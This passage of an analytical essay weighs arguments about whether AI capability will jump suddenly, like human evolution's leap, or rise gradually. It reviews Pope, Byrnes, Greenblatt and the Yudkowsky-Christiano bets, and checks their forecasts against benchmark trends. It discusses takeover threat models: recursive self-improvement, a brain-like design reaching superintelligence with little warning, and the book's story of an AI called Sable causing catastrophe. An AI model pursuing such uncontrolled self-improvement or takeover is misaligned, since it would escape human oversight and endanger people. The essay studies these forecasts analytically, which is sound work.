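Pope argued that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they use most of their computing power on one large training run. He doubted that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune the design of GPT-4, its leading model at the time, as it did for the final run. Developers would be in evolution's position if they trained millions of small networks, deleted each one soon afterwards and kept only slight changes to the design.

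Developers also lose earlier work when they train each new model from scratch, but reusing it would gain them far less than Pope says humans gained from culture. Each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing all that work would add about 11%. If each uses three times as much, reusing it would add 50%.

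Pope compared evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns. The company's cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, so other carmakers could learn almost nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

He thought that people became good at so many things because science kept widening what they could learn from, so he saw no reason to expect a language model to suddenly become more general unless its training data widened too. He still considered a fast takeoff possible. AIs might do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they might gather useful new data very quickly, for example by running biology experiments. He expected either to be less abrupt than the rise of culture.

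### Two replies to Pope

The essay won first prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran, and two critics replied at length. Pope had argued that there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI if we understand what caused the human leap and that cause is absent from AI development. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that we do not understand the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, argues that the cause is present in AI development, and that Pope's conclusion would not follow even if it were absent.

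In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit points out that animals passed on more than genes long before humans existed. Parents teach by example, a mother's hormones affect her young before birth, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons are "mirror neurons", which fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. If monkeys were already so well equipped to copy, Kulveit finds it suspicious that copying could still bring an enormous gain. The monkey example supports this less than it seems to, because monkeys imitate poorly despite having these neurons.

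He suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution. An idea spreads if each person who holds it passes it to more than one other person on average. Once ideas began to spread this way, they could compete and improve across many brains at once, which led to discoveries such as fire and language.

Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes an ape 50% fitter. Apes could have more than enough memory to hold the string and gain nothing until one of them discovered it. If human history was like this, AI could be one discovery away from a leap, however efficiently developers train it. Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about strong conclusions from evolution, and doesn't claim that history was like this, only that nobody knows enough to rule it out.

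Kulveit also thinks that AI learning is obviously inefficient. In 2023, a user could explain something new to GPT-4, but the model would remember none of it in the next conversation. This resembles the loss that Pope described in animals, and it is a better candidate for hidden waste than the training runs he discussed. Companies can recover some of what is lost by saving notes or training the next model on old conversations, so it is hard to estimate how much a complete fix would help.

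Readers disagreed about when the human leap took place. One claimed that Neanderthal tools hardly changed in 500,000 years, whereas human technology accelerated throughout the history of our species. Another thought that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more capable than other hominins, and that farming was the real turning point. Farming began independently in six places, among peoples who had long lived apart, so a lucky mutation or a single discovery does not explain it well. Larger populations or a warmer climate could have made farming worthwhile in many places. Such a leap is better evidence about the conditions that suit a whole species than about the design of minds.

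In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argues that Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble the mechanism Pope says is missing. Mowshowitz compares AIs that do AI research to people who work out better ways to train other people, and AIs that look for useful data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. If human-level researchers could work at machine speed and in many copies, he sees nothing to stop progress from becoming orders of magnitude faster.

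He expects AIs to help for some years, followed by months in which people are mostly uninvolved. He compares these periods with the decades of the information age, the centuries of industry and the millennia of farming. The resulting sequence looks more like Hanson's series of growth modes than Soares's sharp turn. His argument applies to language models if they become good enough at research, but it depends little on human evolution.

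Mowshowitz also asks what we would think if civilisation had developed over millions of years through small, steady gains. We would presumably expect steadier progress from AI, so the history we have must be some evidence for a leap in AI. This reasoning holds for anyone who is unsure why humans pulled ahead, but not for someone who is certain of the cause and certain that it is absent from AI.

Nobody should be that certain of Pope's premises, so his claim of "no evidence" is too strong, but his explanation can still make the human leap much weaker evidence. Suppose the leap would otherwise raise someone's estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 20% to 45%. If they are 80% sure that both premises are true, their estimate should rise only to about 25%.

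### Byrnes and the missing parts of culture

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, from early 2025, he compares AI training to how a brain learns in one lifetime, and compares the programmers who write the learning algorithm to evolution.

But he thinks that Pope explained only how people produce ideas and pass them on. To make progress, people also have to select the good ideas and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense.

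Developers can supply such judgement from outside in a few fields. The rules of chess determine who won, and the program Lean can check a mathematical proof. Nothing similar exists for running a business or planning a war. Byrnes thought the language models of the time could absorb human ideas but could not select ideas and build on them in a lasting way. An AI that could do all of this might go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt's.

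This is a good reply to the idea that the human leap was a single event that is now over, because people are still accumulating knowledge. It also does not settle which systems will make a similar leap. Byrnes accepted that language models might acquire the missing abilities within a year, and that unreleased ones might already be doing so. He expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

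### A brain-like design

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes is more definite. He predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different design, "brain-like AGI", will do so with very little warning. He believes human brains have a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack.

Byrnes draws his evidence mostly from the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out blank. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the small human genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans, with eight billion copies of one brain design, invented farming, science and rockets. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created their own, whereas a language model trained without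 grammatical text would not start to produce it.

The small-change claim plays only a supporting role here and fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. Chimpanzees have a cortex with the same layers as ours, so they presumably have much the same learning algorithm, yet they don't do science. If the cortex is what makes humans intelligent, something else, such as its size or the culture around it, must explain why chimpanzees do so much less with it. An early brain-like AI might likewise be no more useful than a chimpanzee. That would fit Byrnes's expectation that the new design will look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses us.

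Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and that one gaming graphics chip might be enough. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his limit is about 2 × 10^22, a fiftieth of Cotra's lifetime anchor. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system.

He also expects that getting from the first version of brain-like AI that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence will take very little work. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, where *AI 2027* envisions millions, and at most about two calendar years. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but, he argues, ties them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would be more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would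 have to learn its way up to human level, and the same process would then take it beyond that level.

Like Soares's argument, Byrnes's doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much emphasis on AI that does excellent AI research, because an AI would reach that stage only after the critical leap.

Byrnes answers people who ask why nobody has already found such a valuable design by pointing to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed. But few people were looking for a better suitcase, whereas researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. Byrnes takes their failure as a sign that the discovery is still to come, though it could equally mean that the design is not simple.

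### Objections to the sudden version

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 1* much as Christiano would have. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will run a less efficient version of the same design on a far larger cluster and get a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new design with language models. A simple core does not guarantee quick progress. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to develop such models.

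He was not persuaded by AlphaZero. He estimated that such a system needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. That increase could take years for a company that already uses all the chips it can get, but a group whose system runs on one chip could rent 300 in an afternoon. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the first useful version needs little computation, and the only part of Byrnes's case that supports this is his estimate of how much computation a brain needs.

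Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. They argued that natural selection can keep a change only if it helps the animal straight away, so each part of the brain must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers who find them one by one should get a somewhat better AI each time. In 2008, Yudkowsky had conceded much the same about his missing gear.

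Engineers don't have to follow evolution's order, however. One commenter pointed out that inventors developed the steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that a partly finished brain-like AI could do only what language models could already do, so it would not impress anyone. On this view, progress that is gradual for the people working on the design could seem sudden to everybody else. Better language models would make the surprise greater, because a new design would have to improve further before anyone noticed it.

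Other readers doubted that the cortex works so differently from existing AI. One quoted the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who had modelled a deeper part of the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a language model and that the abilities language models lack come from other brain regions. If so, developers could add the missing parts to their existing systems. Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict each other, which is a good reason to be unsure that it is simple or that it would take few resources to imitate.

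### The 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first chapter opens with a parable in which gods play a game with the species of the Earth. Two million years ago, the god of the hominins announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods are baffled, since hominins have no armour, claws or poison. The god of redwoods asks where in a hominin's body the rocket fuel will come from, and a god of bacteria says that brains have not been much of an advantage so far.

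This closely resembles *Surprised by Brains*, where the Skeptic asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes. The parable also keeps the claim that algorithms matter more than size. When the god of whales objects that whales have larger brains, the hominins' god replies that design matters as well as size. The parable leaves out the 2008 discussion of why chimpanzees could not share in the gains and the 2021 dispute about whether AI developers select for different things than evolution does.

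The parable has the same strengths and weaknesses as the dialogue. It also gives little information about speed, since its hominins still take two million years to reach the moon.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the kind of system they have in mind with Sable, the AI in the book's later story of a catastrophe. Sable is a successor to language models that has a lasting memory and thinks better when it runs on more chips at once. Their argument, unlike Byrnes's, therefore doesn't require developers to abandon language models before the leap.

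### Present systems and future designs

After an exchange with Greenblatt, Byrnes looked into the claim that many algorithmic improvements have made language models steadily more efficient. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argued that the claim is somewhat misleading. He thinks that where it is true, it reflects language models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not share. He stood by his original forecast.

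Steady progress in language models is therefore weak evidence against Byrnes, since he expects the leap to come from something else. His one forecast that language models could disprove is that they will never be able to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would lose his main reason for expecting the leap to come from a different design. He suggested that the new design could arrive in 5 to 25 years, but admitted that nobody knows.

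Pope makes the most definite prediction about present systems, which is that they will not suddenly become more general without new kinds of training data. If a model mastered several distant fields after a minor design change, with the same data, that would be strong evidence against Pope and for Soares. Soares's prediction also covers language models, but he gives no date or level of ability, so it is compatible with almost any amount of gradual progress before a sudden jump in generality.

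Greenblatt thought that present systems provided some evidence about Byrnes's scenario. People who expected a gradual takeoff had predicted enormous investment in weaker AI first, while the older picture of a small team in a basement implied nothing in particular about investment. He thought the spending since then favoured the gradual view by about two to one, which would lower someone's probability for the basement scenario from one in two to one in three. He himself gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. But he gave about a 10% chance that some sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress would happen before AI can fully automate AI research.

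## Has AI progress looked more like a jump or a trend?

Greenblatt's two-to-one estimate relied on one old forecast, about investment. When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on Discord in September 2021, they made several other forecasts that people can now check. They struggled to find any that would distinguish their views, because Yudkowsky also thought AI might progress fairly steadily for years, though he denied that it would stay steady to the end.

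### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano was most specific about coding tools. He thought Codex, then a few weeks old, was not yet useful, and guessed that its annual revenue would quickly reach some figure below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

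Christiano's curve, starting from $10 million in 2021, reaches $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that one product, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its public launch. By February 2026 the company put the rate above $2.5 billion. Income from coding tools therefore grew far faster than Christiano guessed, although it did not start from zero, since programmers had been paying for weaker assistants since 2022. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like this one. He deserves some credit for that, but almost any income would have fitted his forecast.

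Christiano forecast trillions of dollars in AI investment before takeoff, though he thought the world was spending only about $10 billion a year on AI research and development in 2021. Yudkowsky said that this future, which also included trillions in revenue, sounded almost prohibited by his model. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year, up from $410 billion the year before, much of it for AI. Revenues are still far below a trillion dollars, but Christiano was clearly closer on investment. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument about neglected prototypes.

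Christiano did worse with Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. He predicted that competitors would erode its huge profit margins and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He was willing to use the chipmaker TSMC for the comparison. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold since the conversation and TSMC's about two and a half times. This is weak evidence against his expectation that rivals in a rich, crowded field will soon catch up with a leader.

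Yudkowsky expected world output to grow on trend until an AI suddenly ended the world, while Christiano thought a year of 10% growth before then was very likely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) later put the probability of four consecutive years of more than 10% growth before 2045 above 25%. He noted that Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only when the end looked close. World output still grows by about 3% a year, but too little time has passed for this to favor either view.

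Christiano's four-year doubling test remains undecided because output has not doubled within four years or within one. Even if growth jumped to 19% a year in 2027 and stayed there, the four-year doubling would not be complete until the end of 2030.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky finally agreed to bet on how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this annual contest, high-school students work on six hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In the post that sets out the bet, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% or more, and Christiano treated this as 16%.

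Christiano explained how he would judge the result on a prediction market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer can check. It had to keep to the contest's time limits, it would get no partial credit, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved the first five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs.

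Christiano seems to have accepted that he lost the bet. A commenter on his post reports that the market resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed it. Before the contest, Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he and Christiano would probably work out how the bet had settled. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky ever formally declared it settled, though as the winner he had little reason to object. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano gets no measurable credit for being right about that problem.

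Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's way of forecasting is the better one. Christiano calls this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he and Yudkowsky had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92% and 84%.

The medal is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano pointed out that he had never worked on automated theorem proving, that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that investment in the field had been low. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the two forecasts reflected the men's views on takeoff, and gold was otherwise 12% likely whoever is right, then gold had a probability of 12.8% on Yudkowsky's view and 11.2% on Christiano's. The medal would then multiply the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view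 by only 1.14.

| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view before the medal | After, if the bet fully tested the two views | After, if there was a one-in-five chance that it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 75% | 86% | 77% |

Christiano had expected to make a larger change. He wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. He reasoned that it would show that progress depended on engineering effort and social factors rather than on a slow, smooth increase in the scale of machine learning. A change that large seems unwarranted for this medal, since both companies said they had used fairly general language models.

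The medal was also a smaller jump than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team, which run from 5 for the easiest 2025 problem to 50 for the hardest. The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or less, and one of Google's models had already solved a problem rated 30 that May. The 2025 contest also had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. With a second, the same models might well have won silver.

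In 2024 a Google system scored 28 points, one short of gold, though it took longer than the rules allow. The bet could only be won or lost, so its result didn't show that the score had risen by seven points in a year.

Progress in mathematics was faster than people expected. According to one count in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, forecasters' median date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in the field had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. This doesn't establish that there was a jump, because the trend may have been steeper than people predicted.

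This is also the best case for checking Christiano's forecast that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He expected AI's impact to double in about a year around the point where it matches people, whereas a very fast takeoff would imply weeks. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company's models had gone from 12% on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, to IMO gold in about 15 months. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859.

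If that proof stands, AI took about two and a half years to go from failing a school contest to outdoing every living mathematician on a famous problem. Chess programs took decades to get from beginner to champion. But two and a half years left plenty of time for weaker systems to appear and for people to notice them.

### A steady index and a sudden score

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen quite steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Growth therefore sped up once, from roughly 8 points a year to 15, but the score did not jump.

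No company has pulled far ahead on it either. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The lead has also changed on another broad index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

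Progress on single tests has looked very different. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in late July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI claims 98% for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch corrected many of the problems in June, so the earliest and latest scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections alone can't explain a gain this large.

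GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier. That was close to the index's trend, but the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 was far above all previous scores.

These results are compatible because a test measures ability only within a limited range. An AI well below that range scores almost nothing, and one well above it scores almost everything. Suppose that the odds of solving a puzzle triple every month, starting from a 0.5% chance:

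| Months since launch | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 79% |
| 7 | 92% |

The AI in this example never improves suddenly, but someone who looked only in the first and sixth months would report a breakthrough. The example also fits the real scores well, giving 29% after four months and about 64% in early September. Three scores, from models by two companies, are too few to prove that ability grew steadily, but they give no reason to think it jumped.

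Alexander makes the same point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by imagining an AI whose IQ triples every year. It gets a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

A smooth curve is of limited use for forecasting if you don't know where on it the important abilities will appear. The blogger Gwern made this point about perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. GPT-3 roughly continued the existing trend in perplexity, but nobody could have said beforehand which level would make a model useful. Yudkowsky thought this made such trends nearly worthless for predicting what he cared about. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict jobs, income or any other benchmark directly, and that Yudkowsky should propose a measure if he disliked these.

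Christiano's reply is fair, but his guess about Codex shows how hard such predictions are. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published its own record of improvement in November 2026 and proposed a new use for perplexity, as a measure for pacing AI development.

### What a human-like leap would look like

Human evolution also combined fairly smooth growth in brain size with a sudden advance in technology. A smooth curve for AI is therefore evidence against a similar leap only if it measures something comparable to human technology, and perplexity is more like brain size.

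Epoch's index is more informative, because its tests come from different fields. If a modest change to an AI's design improved it as broadly as Yudkowsky thinks a small change improved apes, scores on many tests should jump together, and the index should jump too. No such jump has happened, but its absence is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, who never said that one would come by 2026. If the chance of a jump by now was 30% under his view, its absence multiplies the odds against that view by about 1.4.

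A sudden gain on one test is weak evidence of a jump in AI progress. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing general ability, because its makers designed it to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. But Astra scored 99.9% when it ran inside software that OpenAI helped design, and 37 points less on the same day with the standard software. The ARC Prize Foundation also says that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, since closed puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

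The evolutionary argument depends most on whether skills transfer to work they were not selected for. AI companies have made their largest recent gains by rewarding models for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If that training also made models good at work that nobody can check quickly, AI progress would look much more like human evolution.

So far, gains on tasks that can be checked automatically seem to have carried over only partly to other tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The IMO result is some evidence that the gains do carry over. Epoch AI found five complete proofs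 without a logical gap, even though the models wrote them in ordinary language and no program could check them automatically.

### Longer tasks and faster progress

METR estimates AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete about half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and similar models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from a 40-hour week to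 a 2,000-hour year in about 20 months.

This smooth trend may not describe ordinary work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in practice. He adds that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Tests favour tasks with a clear result, which much real research does not have.

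Another METR report from the same month suggests that progress has nevertheless sped up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic had parts of the report redacted, including the analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

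The finding may differ from Epoch's steady 14 points a year because Epoch follows the best public model from any company, while METR also saw models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone with only the public models could argue that progress stepped up once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. With the unreleased models included, the step looks more like part of a general acceleration. Whether progress looks like a jump can therefore depend on how many of the intermediate systems an observer sees.

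METR's factor of two is close to the first in the sequence of ever-shorter doublings that Christiano described in 2021, though part of it has causes other than AI. If the next doubling takes many months, it will fit his sequence, but a jump from twofold to a hundredfold within weeks would be much closer to what Yudkowsky feared.
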